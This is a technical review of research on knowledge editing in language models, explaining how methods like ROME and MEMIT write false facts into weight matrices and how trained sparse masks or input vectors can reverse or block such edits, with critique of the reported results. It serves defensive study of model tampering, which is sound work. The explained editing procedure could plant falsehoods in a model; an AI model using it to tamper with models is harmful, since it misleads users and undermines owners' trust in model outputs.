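# Sparse weight masks that reverse or block knowledge edits in language models

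## How a fact is edited into a model's weights, and what reversing it means

A knowledge edit is a small, calculated change to a language model's weights that makes the model state a different fact. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and retraining them to correct one outdated answer takes a lot of computing time. Editing methods instead rewrite one or a few of the model's weight matrices. Developers can use edits to correct errors, and attackers can use them to plant falsehoods. Edit reversal tries to restore what the model said before the edit.

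In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) proposed reversing edits by switching off certain weights in the edited matrix, the same ones for every fact. Their method is called One Mask here. In their example of an edit, the original model completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "radium", and the edited model completes it with "krypton". Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject (Marie Curie), relation (discovered) and object. Radium is the original object, o, and krypton is the edited object, o*.

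### The MLP matrix as a memory

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector (a list of numbers) per token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds two terms to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network made of two matrices, works on each token separately. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector of token i after layer l is

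$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where a is the attention term and m the MLP term. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. In the Curie prompt that final token is "discovered", so anything the model retrieves at the position of "Curie" has to travel there through attention.

Meng and colleagues looked for the point at which a fact enters the stream. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements and added random noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model's answer wrong. Then they restored internal vectors from the noise-free run one at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. Restoring vectors in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect. At that position, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability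 by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They hypothesized that mid-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

This led them to treat the second MLP matrix, W, as a memory. The first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the subject's vector into a key k, and W turns the key into a value v = Wk, which goes into the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600, so W has about ten million weights. Each column of W contributes to the output for every key with a nonzero entry in the matching position, so no weight belongs to a single fact, and switching off even one can affect many subjects.

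### ROME: writing one fact

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this view. The method needs a key for the subject and a value that produces the new answer.

The key is the average of the model's key vectors at the last token of "Marie Curie", taken over 50 inputs that each put a short random prefix before the name. This step doesn't use the relation, so the value alone has to encode "discovered krypton". The edited matrix will also output something close to that value in other sentences about Curie.

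The value is a vector v* that makes "krypton" likely after the prompt when it replaces the MLP's normal output at the end of the name. It is found by gradient descent, with all the model's weights held fixed. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Marie Curie is a", which is meant to keep the model describing her as a scientist while the edit changes what she discovered.

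What remains is to alter W so that it maps k to v*. Call the change Δ. The edited matrix W + Δ must satisfy (W + Δ)k = v*, so Δ has to supply the missing part r = v* − Wk. It should also disturb the keys already in use as little as possible. With those keys as the columns of a matrix K, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k = r$$

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, describe ROME in this form, as preservation of old keys plus memorisation of a new one. To solve it, write C = KKᵀ and attach a vector of Lagrange multipliers λ to the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives ΔC = λkᵀ, and therefore Δ = λkᵀC⁻¹. Putting this into Δk = r fixes λ as r divided by the number kᵀC⁻¹k. The update is

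$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Nobody can list every key that a trained model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The update is rank one, meaning that it is one column vector times one row vector, but it generally changes almost every entry of the matrix.

The formula also gives the edit's side effects, since the output for another key k′ shifts by r multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k. In an invented example with two-entry keys, ordinary text produces keys that are large in the first entry and small in the second, so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If Curie's key is (1, 1), the output shifts by about 1% of r for a key of (1, 0) and about 99% of r for a key of (0, 1). Without the weighting by C⁻¹, both would shift by half of r. ROME thus places the edit in directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

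*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes ROME as editing the MLP's second matrix in the same preset layer for every fact. The default is layer 6 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Edits to unrelated facts therefore change the same matrix. If they didn't, searching for one set of critical positions would make little sense.

An edit of this kind also changes less than a change of belief would. Meng and colleagues note that the associations are directional, so a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits. This is one reason to suspect that an edit may suppress a fact without erasing it.

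### MEMIT and its successors

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method named MEMIT. They gave up the demand that every key hit its value exactly and minimised the total squared error over old and new associations together. With the new keys as columns of K₁ and the missing parts as columns of R, the update for one layer is

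$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Here C₀ has the same role as C, but it is scaled by a factor that sets how much weight old associations get relative to new ones. The reported typical value of this factor is 15,000.

MEMIT spreads the change over several consecutive layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8. It then gives layer 3 an update meant to close one sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target. Because changing one layer alters the input of all later ones, MEMIT recomputes the activations before updating the next layer. Layer 4 gets a fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 gets all that is left, so each layer contributes a roughly equal share.

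ROME and MEMIT are closely related. When Gupta and colleagues restricted both to single edits in a single layer, a stabilised version of ROME had almost the same combined score for success, rewording and side effects as MEMIT (89.57 and 89.51 on GPT-2 XL, and 92.34 for both on GPT-J). A mask that works on both methods is therefore evidence about one family of edits rather than two independent confirmations.

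Four later methods modify these updates, and researchers have since tested reversal on them as well:

- AlphaEdit: Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, project the update so that its effect on a large sample of preserved keys is zero, or nearly zero in practice, where MEMIT only keeps that effect small.
- PRUNE: Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, shrink the largest singular values of the accumulated update, which measure its strength along its main directions, to protect general abilities over a long series of edits.
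- RECT: *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes setting part of the update's entries to zero and keeping only a top share, again to protect general abilities.
- CoME: Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, subtract a component that encodes the outdated fact while they write the new one.

Only CoME acts on the old fact directly. In the running example, it is meant to weaken "radium" in the same step that installs "krypton".

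### CounterFact and the measures of success

Experiments on editing and reversal rely heavily on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues compiled for ROME. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement and adds two rewordings of the prompt, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not change, and three openings for free-text generation. The replacements are deliberately false because a model is easy to edit when it already gives the new answer a fairly high probability. CounterFact's false objects start with low scores compared with the true ones.

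An edit counts as effective if the edited model gives o* a higher probability than o. On 7,500 records, ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL were effective in 100% of cases, after rounding, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompts were reworded. For the neighbouring subjects, the edited model gave the true object the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing.

Reversal success rate (RSR) makes the same comparison in the opposite direction. Holmov and colleagues define it as the share of edited facts for which the masked model (the edited model with the mask applied) gives the original object a higher probability than the edited one. RSR depends only on which of these two probabilities is higher, so a masked model that gave the original object "radium" 0.2%, the edited object "krypton" 0.1% and "polonium" 60% would still count as a success.

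RSR also doesn't compare the reversed model with the original. Unedited GPT-2 XL already preferred the false object in 22.2% of the records that Meng and colleagues tested. A perfect restoration would therefore score only about 78%, and a higher RSR would mean that the reversal had overshot.

Top-1 overlap closes this gap by comparing the reversed model with the original. It is the share of prompts on which both models have the same most likely next token. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, call it top-1 recovery. Because it checks only one token, two names that begin with the same token count as a match even if they differ afterwards. The most likely token may also not belong to the object. A model may well continue "Marie Curie discovered" with "that" or "the", and agreement on such a word is weak evidence that the reversed model has recovered "radium".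 This is probably common in GPT-2 XL, where Holmov and colleagues measured a mean probability of only 0.045 for original objects before editing.

Perplexity measures general damage. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token of a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Holmov and colleagues compute it on 70,000 tokens of WikiText-2, a standard test corpus. Editing individual facts barely changes perplexity. A batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits raised GPT-2 XL's from 17.80 to 17.90. A good value after reversal therefore shows that the model still predicts ordinary text well, but not which discovery it attributes to Curie.

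### Three aims, and the option of reloading

Restoring the original answer is a behavioural goal, met when the model again continues the prompt with "radium", whatever its weights are. Baser and colleagues pursue it by changing only the input, and they call the result knowledge recovery to distinguish it from reversal in the weights.

Restoring the original weights is a stricter aim than restoring the original answers. It requires removing Δ so that the matrix equals W again, which also brings back every original answer. But a model can give the original answers again without having its original weights. A mask multiplies each entry of the edited matrix by zero or one. A zero sets the entry to 0, where the original model had some other number, and a one leaves the edit's change in place. The masked matrix therefore equals neither the original nor the edited one.

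For comparison, Holmov and colleagues tested simpler pruning rules. They selected the largest weights of the edited matrix and either set them to zero or restored their pre-edit values. Zeroing reversed far more edits, so some of its effect must come from something other than undoing the edit.

Preventing a new edit is a different task from reversing one. The model still outputs "radium", and the defence works if an attempt to install "krypton" fails. Holmov and colleagues test this separately by keeping the mask on while ROME runs. A mask that reverses edits may not prevent them, because an editor might produce the same output through weights that aren't blocked.

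A simple baseline for the first two aims is to reload a trusted copy of the original weights, if one is available. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, copying back one matrix restores the original weights exactly, with no training and no increase in perplexity. A reversal method is useful only where reloading is impossible or would destroy something of value.

In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who has the edited model but neither the original nor the full history of edits, some of which are useful. Suppose the matrix contains the krypton edit and a hundred correct updates. Reloading the original weights would remove all 101. An owner with a list of the correct updates could then write them in again, but without the list they couldn't. Selective reversal is meant for this case. It should make the model behave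 like the original on the chosen facts while it continues to behave like the edited model on the remaining edits.

One Mask trains its mask by comparing the masked model with the original one, so whoever trains the mask already has the original weights. If the edit is the only change to the model, reloading those weights would reverse it without a mask. The mask could still be useful to someone who receives it without the original weights, or whose model contains other changes that reloading would erase.

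## The reversal experiment: one mask trained on many edits

ROME's update depends on the key and value of each fact, so an edit about Marie Curie changes the matrix differently from an edit about a footballer's position. Holmov and colleagues argue that all these updates still depend on the same subset of weights. To find that subset, they trained a single mask on many edits together. They then tested the mask on edits to facts outside the training set, which a mask fitted only to the training facts would rarely reverse.

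### Training the mask

Training starts with the edits themselves. For ROME, the editor runs once per fact, each time on a fresh copy of the original model. Every training fact i therefore has its own edited matrix Ŵᵢ, which contains one edit and stays frozen from then on. Training changes only the mask K, which has the same size as the matrix and is the same for all facts. The masked matrix for fact i is

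$$K \odot \hat{W}_i$$

where ⊙ multiplies the entries in matching positions.

Gradient descent works by small steps, and there are no small steps between zero and one. During training K therefore holds values in between. Each value comes from an unrestricted parameter θ through the sigmoid function:

$$K = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta}{\tau}\right) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how close these values lie to 0 or 1. It starts at 6 and falls during training, which gradually pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The parameters start at around 0.85, which biases the mask towards keeping weights. At τ = 6, a parameter of 0.85 gives a mask value of 0.54 and a parameter of −0.5 gives 0.48, so the mask treats the two weights almost alike. At τ = 0.3, the same parameters give 0.94 and 0.16.

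After 300 passes through the training facts, Holmov and colleagues use a threshold to convert the soft mask into a matrix of zeros and ones. They keep the weights with mask values above the threshold and set the rest to zero. The threshold is 0.7 for GPT-2 XL, 0.85 for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for LLaMA-3.2. They chose each value as a compromise between removing few weights and reversing many edits.

MEMIT instead edits all the training facts into one model at once, and in GPT-2 XL it changes layers 13 to 17. The mask covers only layer 17, so the matrices in the other four layers keep their changes. Since MEMIT spreads the edit roughly equally across the five layers, most of it remains after masking. A successful mask must therefore either counteract the earlier layers or leave the edit too weak to keep the edited object ahead of the alternatives.

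### What the training objective rewards

Training uses three penalties. The restoration penalty applies until the original object o scores 3 logits higher than the edited object o*. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a lead of 3 makes o about 20 times as probable as o*.

A sparsity penalty keeps the mask from switching off more than 10% of the matrix. Without this limit, training could remove the edit by disabling most of the layer.

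The remaining penalty compares the masked model's next-token probabilities with those of the original model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

This term has a weight of 3.26 and its own temperature, which rises from 1.64 to 4.30 during training. A higher temperature flattens both distributions, so low-probability tokens count for more in the comparison.

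In the usual notation for a margin and a cap, with s for scores and S for the share of weights switched off, the objective for one fact is

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\left(0,\;3-(s_o-s_{o^*})\right)+\max\left(0,\;S-0.10\right)+3.26\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{original}}\,\|\,P_{\text{masked}}\right)$$

The restoration and KL terms can conflict. If the original model gave "radium" only five times the probability of "krypton", the KL term would pull the ratio back towards five, while the restoration term would keep pushing it towards twenty.

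Training the mask requires the original and edited objects of every training fact for the restoration term, and the original model's outputs for the KL term. Whoever trains the mask must also know which editing method to imitate and in which layer, because they produce the training edits themselves. Applying a trained mask requires only the mask and the edited model.

### A worked example with four weights

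In this invented example the matrix has four weights, and its two outputs are the scores of o and o*:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A fact with the key (1, 0) produces the output (2, 1), so o wins by 1. An edit then changes one weight from 1 to 4:

$$\hat{W}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The missing part r is (0, 3), and all of it goes into the first column because the key's second entry is zero. The output becomes (2, 4), so o* leads by 2. ROME would make the same edit if the matrix C of old keys were the identity matrix.

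A mask that sets the 4 to zero changes the output to (2, 0), so o scores highest again, but it doesn't restore the original 1. Losing the 1 also affects other inputs. For an unrelated key (1, 1), the original matrix gives (2, 2) and the masked one gives (2, 1). If the second output scores the right answer for that key, the mask makes the wrong answer score higher instead of tying.

The next table gives the penalties for the first key, with the two outputs treated as logits over a two-token vocabulary and the KL temperature left at 1.

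| Matrix | Output | Restoration | Sparsity | KL × 3.26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Edited | (2, 4) | 5 | 0 | 3.28 | 8.28 |
| Edited and masked | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.42 |

The lead of o over o* is −2 in the edited matrix, 5 short of the margin. Masking raises the lead to 2 and cuts the restoration penalty to 1. The mask removes one weight in four, which exceeds the 10% cap by 15 percentage points and adds a penalty of 0.15. Removing even one weight from a matrix this small exceeds the cap.

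The original matrix has a higher total than the masked one because its lead of 1 is 2 short of the margin. With these numbers, the mask therefore scores better on the objective than an exact restoration would. In a full-sized model, the KL term also compares thousands of other tokens, which may prevent this. The example still shows why a mask can push the original object further ahead than it was in the original model.

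Gradient descent can find the edited weight without any information about its location. With soft mask values, the lead of o over o* for the key (1, 0) is 2K₁₁ − 4K₂₁. Lowering K₂₁ by 0.1 raises the lead by 0.4, while raising K₁₁ by 0.1 raises it by 0.2. The other two mask values do not affect the lead. Training therefore lowers K₂₁, the mask value at the edited weight, faster than it changes the others.

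Suppose the training set also contains a fact with the key (0, 1), whose original object is scored by the second output and whose edited object is scored by the first. The original output is (0, 1). An edit that changes the top-right weight from 0 to 3 makes it (3, 1). A mask with zeros in the top-right and bottom-left positions now reverses both edits. But an edit that instead lowered the bottom-right weight from 1 to −1 would not be reversed, because the output would be (0, −1) with or without the mask. A shared mask can reverse many edits only if they depend on the same positions, or if switching off those positions happens to weaken the edited objects in some other way.

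### The facts and the models

Holmov and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact and trained masks for GPT-2 XL, Meta's LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights).

| | ROME, training | ROME, test | MEMIT, training | MEMIT, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3,000 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Relations | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Different subjects | 2,986 | 1,697 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
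| Different original objects | 236 | 204 | 174 | 172 |
| Different pairs of original and edited object | 1,284 | 866 | 564 | 580 |
| Facts edited in each model | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Training took about 40 hours on an Nvidia A100 for ROME and about 15 hours for MEMIT, a modest cost for a laboratory.

The test facts are new, but they come from the same ten relations as the training facts, such as a person's native language or a musician's genre. The 3,000 training facts for ROME share only 236 original objects, so many test answers have probably occurred in training with other subjects. A mask could do slightly better by favouring common answers, but the gain is probably limited because an object like "French" can be the original answer in one record and the false replacement in another.

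The ROME and MEMIT halves of the experiment also test different things. Each ROME model contains a single edit, so the scores show how the mask works on 1,700 new edited matrices, but not how it works on a model with many ROME edits. The MEMIT test is closer to that case because 1,000 edits share one model. However, all the training facts are in one edited model and all the test facts are in another, so the MEMIT mask is tested on a thousand new facts but only one new matrix for each language model.

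### How many edits the mask reversed

The masks reversed most of the test edits. The next table gives the range of results across the three models and two editing methods.

| Result on test facts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal success rate (RSR) | 68% | 82% |
| Top-1 overlap with the original model | 60% | 78% |
| Share of the masked layer's weights removed | 4.5% | 15.3% |

The results also hold across different kinds of fact. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, RSR lies between about 75% and 90% depending on the relation, and for MEMIT it is above 70% for most relations.

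At the lowest top-1 overlap, the masked and original models give different top predictions on four out of ten prompts. Holmov and colleagues also compared whole probability distributions and found that, on most of the test facts, those of the masked GPT-2 XL were closer to the original model's than those of the edited model were. The training objective rewards this closeness only on the training facts, so the result on new facts is evidence of generalisation.

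If these facts resemble the ones that Meng and colleagues tested, a perfect restoration of GPT-2 XL would score only about 78%. In the relations where RSR reaches 90%, the mask may therefore have pushed the model past its original behavior, and the margin of 3 makes this more likely.

Because the training and test facts were similar, a further test applied the mask, without retraining, to 1,000 ROME edits from ten other CounterFact relations. RSR was 77% on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2. The GPT-2 XL result is good evidence that the mask doesn't depend on particular relations. The LLaMA-3.2 result is less clear. About two in five edits stayed in place, and the score was at least nine points lower than the same mask's score on familiar relations. Holmov and colleagues wrote that a mask which had memorised relation-specific structure should show a substantial drop. Given the drop on LLaMA-3.2,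 its mask may rely partly on structure specific to the relations it was trained on.

### Effects on ordinary text

Switching off weights that the model uses for other purposes should make it worse at predicting ordinary text. The perplexity results match this expectation for MEMIT but, at first sight, contradict it for ROME.

ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's mean perplexity from 17.80 to 44.51, and the mask brought it down to 25.68. Single edits usually have little effect on perplexity, so a few very damaging ones probably account for much of this increase. Holmov and colleagues list five such cases. In the worst, the edit raised perplexity to 21.8 million, and the mask reduced it to 55.0. In another, the mask reduced perplexity from 1,195.8 to 32.0.

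If the mean of 44.51 is a plain average, it can't include the worst case, which alone would add more than 12,000 to a mean over 1,700 test edits. The mean must either exclude such a case or come from a set of edits without one, so it is a rough guide to the damage that ROME does.

For MEMIT, perplexity rose after masking in every case. On LLaMA-3.2 it rose 16%, from 10.78 to 12.53. MEMIT had done little damage, so the mask had almost nothing to repair that could offset the harm from removing weights.

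The mask probably causes the same loss of quality in the ROME results, but its large improvement to badly damaged models hides the loss. Perplexity with the mask is 25.68, still 44% higher than the original model's 17.80. If a ROME edit had left perplexity at 18, applying the mask would probably make the model worse.

### Simpler ways of choosing the weights

Training a mask is only worthwhile if simpler rules for choosing which weights to prune do worse. Holmov and colleagues compared four such rules on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. Two choose individual weights, either those the edit changed most or those that are largest after the edit. The other two remove entire columns of the matrix, either those with the largest norms or those with the highest average activations.

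| Choice of weights to set to zero | Share removed | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Largest changes made by the edit | 30% | over 90% |
| Largest weights after the edit | about 40% (GPT-2 XL), 50% (LLaMA-3.2) | about 90% |
| Whole columns, by norm or activation | 90–100% | about 90% |
| Trained mask, test facts, all three models | 4.5–15.3% | 68–82% |

In the column results, removing nearly the whole matrix reverses about 90% of edits, more than any of the trained masks. This is expected because the edit is in that matrix, so a high RSR means little on its own. The trained mask achieves a high RSR while removing far fewer weights.

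Choosing weights by the size of the change is the strongest of the simple rules, passing 90% RSR once 30% of the weights are zero. The masks remove far fewer weights, but their highest RSR on test facts is 82%, and at least one of them removes 15.3%. These figures only partly support Holmov and colleagues' conclusion that the masks achieve comparable or better reversal while removing less than 10% of the weights. The comparison uses only RSR, whereas a direct one would remove the same number of weights with each method and also measure perplexity. None of the four rules chooses weights at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much reversal comes from weakening the layer in general.

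The rule also has a practical drawback. The largest changes differ for every edit, and finding them requires subtracting the edited matrix from the original. Anyone who has the original could put it back instead. A trained mask works even for people who have only an edited copy.

### The wording of the claims

According to the paper's abstract, the mask reverses 80% of training edits and "over 70%" of test edits. The second figure fairly describes most of the results, but not those for ROME on Qwen2.5, or those on LLaMA-3.2 when the relations are new. That figure also refers to RSR. Measured by top-1 overlap, the lowest result is 60%.

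"One mask" means one mask for each combination of model and editing method, with the same zeros applied to every fact. A mask for GPT-2 XL couldn't be applied to LLaMA-3.2, whose matrices have different dimensions. ROME and MEMIT also have separate masks for the same model, although Holmov and colleagues argue that both methods target the same weights. The strongest test of that argument is to train a mask on one editing method and apply it to another, as Baser and colleagues later did with five methods.

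In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has about ten million weights, so a mask at the 10% cap switches off about a million. Three thousand facts are too few to determine each of those choices, so many different masks would probably fit the training edits about equally well. The weights that the trained mask switches off may not be the only set the edits depend on.

In their discussion of AI safety, Holmov and colleagues describe the mask as trained on "a small set of edits". The sets contained 3,000 edits for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. They are small compared with CounterFact as a whole, but large compared with the few suspicious answers that the owner of a tampered model might have found.

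The paper reports only one training-set size for each editing method, so it doesn't show how reversal success changes with the number of training edits. The configuration in the official code repository doesn't suggest a smaller number either. Baser and colleagues, who followed it for their own experiments, give it as 1,000 training facts and 1,000 held-out facts. Comparing the 3,000 edits for ROME with the 1,000 for MEMIT doesn't isolate the effect of training-set size, because the editor, the number of edits per model and the share of the edited layers under the mask also differ.

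The missing curve is a minor problem for a defender who has the original model, because they can use facts from CounterFact to produce as many training edits as they want. The curve matters more for the claim that all edits rely on a common structure. If 20 edits were enough to train a mask that reversed 70% of the others, that structure would have to be simple and present in nearly every edit. If success kept rising up to 3,000 edits, the mask might instead combine many partial cuts, each working for some subjects or answers.

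## The retest on five other editing methods, and recovery by a prompt

Holmov and colleagues trained masks only for ROME and MEMIT and left newer editors such as AlphaEdit to future work. Baser and colleagues ran One Mask on AlphaEdit and four other editors as a baseline for their own method, MEMENTO, which restores original answers by adding trained vectors to the model's input without changing the edited weights.

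### The design of the retest

The retest covers GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Meta's instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama3. Of these, only GPT-2 XL was also in the original experiment. The editors are MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME. For each editor, Baser and colleagues used 1,000 CounterFact facts for training and another 1,000 for testing. They didn't include ROME, which supplied half of the original results.

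The five editors differ less than their names suggest. All of them use MEMIT's calculation of keys and values, share its settings and change the same layers of a given model. They differ in how they turn keys and values into an update. AlphaEdit adds its projection, and RECT keeps only the 40% of entries with the largest relative change. CoME runs in the variant that Jung and colleagues built on MEMIT. PRUNE shrinks any singular value σ of the update that exceeds the largest singular value of the original matrix, σ_max:

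$$\sigma \mapsto \sigma_{\max} + \log\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

If σ_max is 10, for example, a singular value of 20 becomes about 10.7, and a value of 9 stays as it is.

Before any reversal, the share of effective edits ranged from 85% (RECT on Llama3) to 97% (MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-J, and AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL).

### One Mask's scores

The table gives One Mask's top-1 recovery in per cent. The first number in each cell is for a mask tested on the editor that produced its training edits, and the second is for a mask tested on a different editor.

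| Editing method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 79 / 76 | 72 / 72 | 62 / 56 |
| AlphaEdit | 78 / 68 | 71 / 70 | 78 / 68 |
| PRUNE | 77 / 76 | 73 / 72 | 64 / 57 |
| RECT | 79 / 79 | 78 / 75 | 65 / 69 |
| CoME | 83 / 78 | 72 / 70 | 65 / 59 |
| Average | 79 / 75 | 73 / 72 | 67 / 62 |

Without transfer, the fifteen scores average 73%. One Mask therefore works on four editors its developers never tried, including CoME, which acts on the old fact directly.

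Baser and colleagues, who measured these scores, developed the rival method MEMENTO and had more reason to tune it than One Mask. Both papers tested One Mask on MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, and the results were close. Baser and colleagues measured 79% and Holmov and colleagues had measured 78%, which suggests that the baseline was run properly. The closest comparison for the Llama models is also reassuring, with 62% on Llama3 and 65% on the smaller LLaMA-3.2.

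No earlier score exists for GPT-J or Llama3. The mask's threshold also depends on the model, and a poor choice would lower the score, but Baser and colleagues don't report which thresholds they used. On Llama3, the mask scores 78% for AlphaEdit and only 62% for MEMIT, although both editors use the same keys, values and layers. The paper doesn't explain this gap.

Part of each score may also come from failed edits, which can leave the original answer in place without any mask. In the original experiment, GPT-2 XL with MEMIT edits matched the unedited model on 14.4% of prompts before masking. For LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen2.5, the figure was below 1%. The retest does not include this pre-masking figure for its models.

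### Transfer between editors

To test transfer, Baser and colleagues trained a mask on one editor's edits and applied it to a model that another editor had changed. The scores range from 56% to 79% and average 70%, about three points below the average without transfer. The paper gives one transfer score per editor and model, presumably an average over the other four editors, so it doesn't show how well masks transfer between particular pairs of editors.

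Such a small loss suggests that the five editors share a weak point. They are all variations on MEMIT, so the test mainly shows that the later steps, such as PRUNE's compression or RECT's trimming, don't remove it from MEMIT's update. AlphaEdit loses the most, ten points on both GPT-2 XL and Llama3. Its projection changes the directions in which the update acts, which may be why its masks have less in common with the others'.

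Neither paper moves a mask between ROME and MEMIT, and neither covers meta-learning editors, in which a second network predicts the weight changes.

The transfer results would have been more informative with a check of whether the masks for MEMIT and AlphaEdit switch off mostly the same weights. They also needed a comparison with a random mask that has the same number of zeros, which the original experiment lacked too.

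### How MEMENTO works

Before the first layer, a language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector called an embedding. MEMENTO puts 16 extra vectors in front of these embeddings. The extra vectors don't have to match any real token, and gradient descent adjusts them while the edited weights stay fixed. If Π stands for the extra vectors, q for the tokens of the question and W_E for the model's table of embeddings, the new input is

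$$x = [\,\Pi\,;\,W_E[q]\,]$$

In GPT-2 XL each of the 16 vectors has 1,600 entries, so training sets 25,600 numbers. One Mask trains about ten million for the same model. The vectors are the same for every question. They could favour common answers, but they can't store a separate answer for each of a thousand new facts, so most of the information about those answers must come from the edited model.

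The training objective adds up four terms:

- The recovery term favours a high probability for the original object.
- The preference term favours a lead of the original object over the edited one.
- The fluency term penalises changes in the model's predictions on ten generic sentences when the vectors precede them.
- The distillation term pulls the predictions for each question towards those of the original model.

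The preference term differs from the margin in One Mask. Let ℓ be the average log probability per token of an answer. With the published settings, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\left(2(\ell_o-\ell_{o^*})-0.5\right)$$

where σ is now the sigmoid function. If the original object trails by 1, the penalty is about 2.58, and if it leads by 1, the penalty is about 0.20. One Mask's penalty disappears once the original object leads by 3. This one never reaches zero, so training always has some incentive to push the original object further ahead.

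Training MEMENTO requires the same information as training One Mask. Using the trained vectors requires only the edited model and a way to feed it embeddings directly. Training took 0.5 to 1.6 hours on one Nvidia H200, and the vectors changed the time per answer by less than 5%.

Baser and colleagues chose the number of vectors by trying seven values, from 1 to 64, on MEMIT edits. A single vector recovered 54% to 58%. The scores for 16 vectors are identical to those in the main results, so the researchers probably chose the number using the same facts as in the final test. This gives MEMENTO a small advantage at most, since eight vectors averaged 79% on these edits and 16 averaged 81%.

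### MEMENTO's scores against One Mask's

The next table averages the scores over the five editors, in per cent.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Mask | 79.2 | 73.2 | 66.8 | 73.1 |
| One Mask, transfer | 75.4 | 71.8 | 61.8 | 69.7 |
| MEMENTO | 77.6 | 79.2 | 83.4 | 80.1 |
| MEMENTO, transfer | 76.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| MEMENTO, ordinary text tokens | 52.4 | 48.4 | 46.2 | 49.0 |

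MEMENTO's average of 80.07% is seven percentage points above One Mask's, reported as a relative improvement of 9.58%. MEMENTO scores higher in twelve of the fifteen combinations and ties in one, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL. One Mask scores higher on GPT-2 XL for PRUNE (77% against 72%) and CoME (83% against 77%). With 1,000 test facts, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so several of MEMENTO's narrow wins could be due to chance, but One Mask's two wins probably aren't. The published settings list a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

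GPT-2 XL is also the only model on which One Mask has the higher average. From GPT-2 XL to Llama3, One Mask's average falls by 12 points while MEMENTO's rises by 6. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size, and these three also differ in design and training. All three are small and old by 2026 standards, and the falling scores are a reason not to assume that masks would work as well on current large models.

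MEMENTO's vectors can worsen a model's predictions of ordinary text more than a mask does. For MEMIT edits, they raised perplexity by 74% on GPT-2 XL, 97% on GPT-J and 7% on Llama3, while the original MEMIT mask raised it by 6% on GPT-2 XL. This damage is easier to avoid, because a user can leave the vectors out when a question is unrelated to a suspected edit. Baser and colleagues report no perplexity for the masks they trained themselves.

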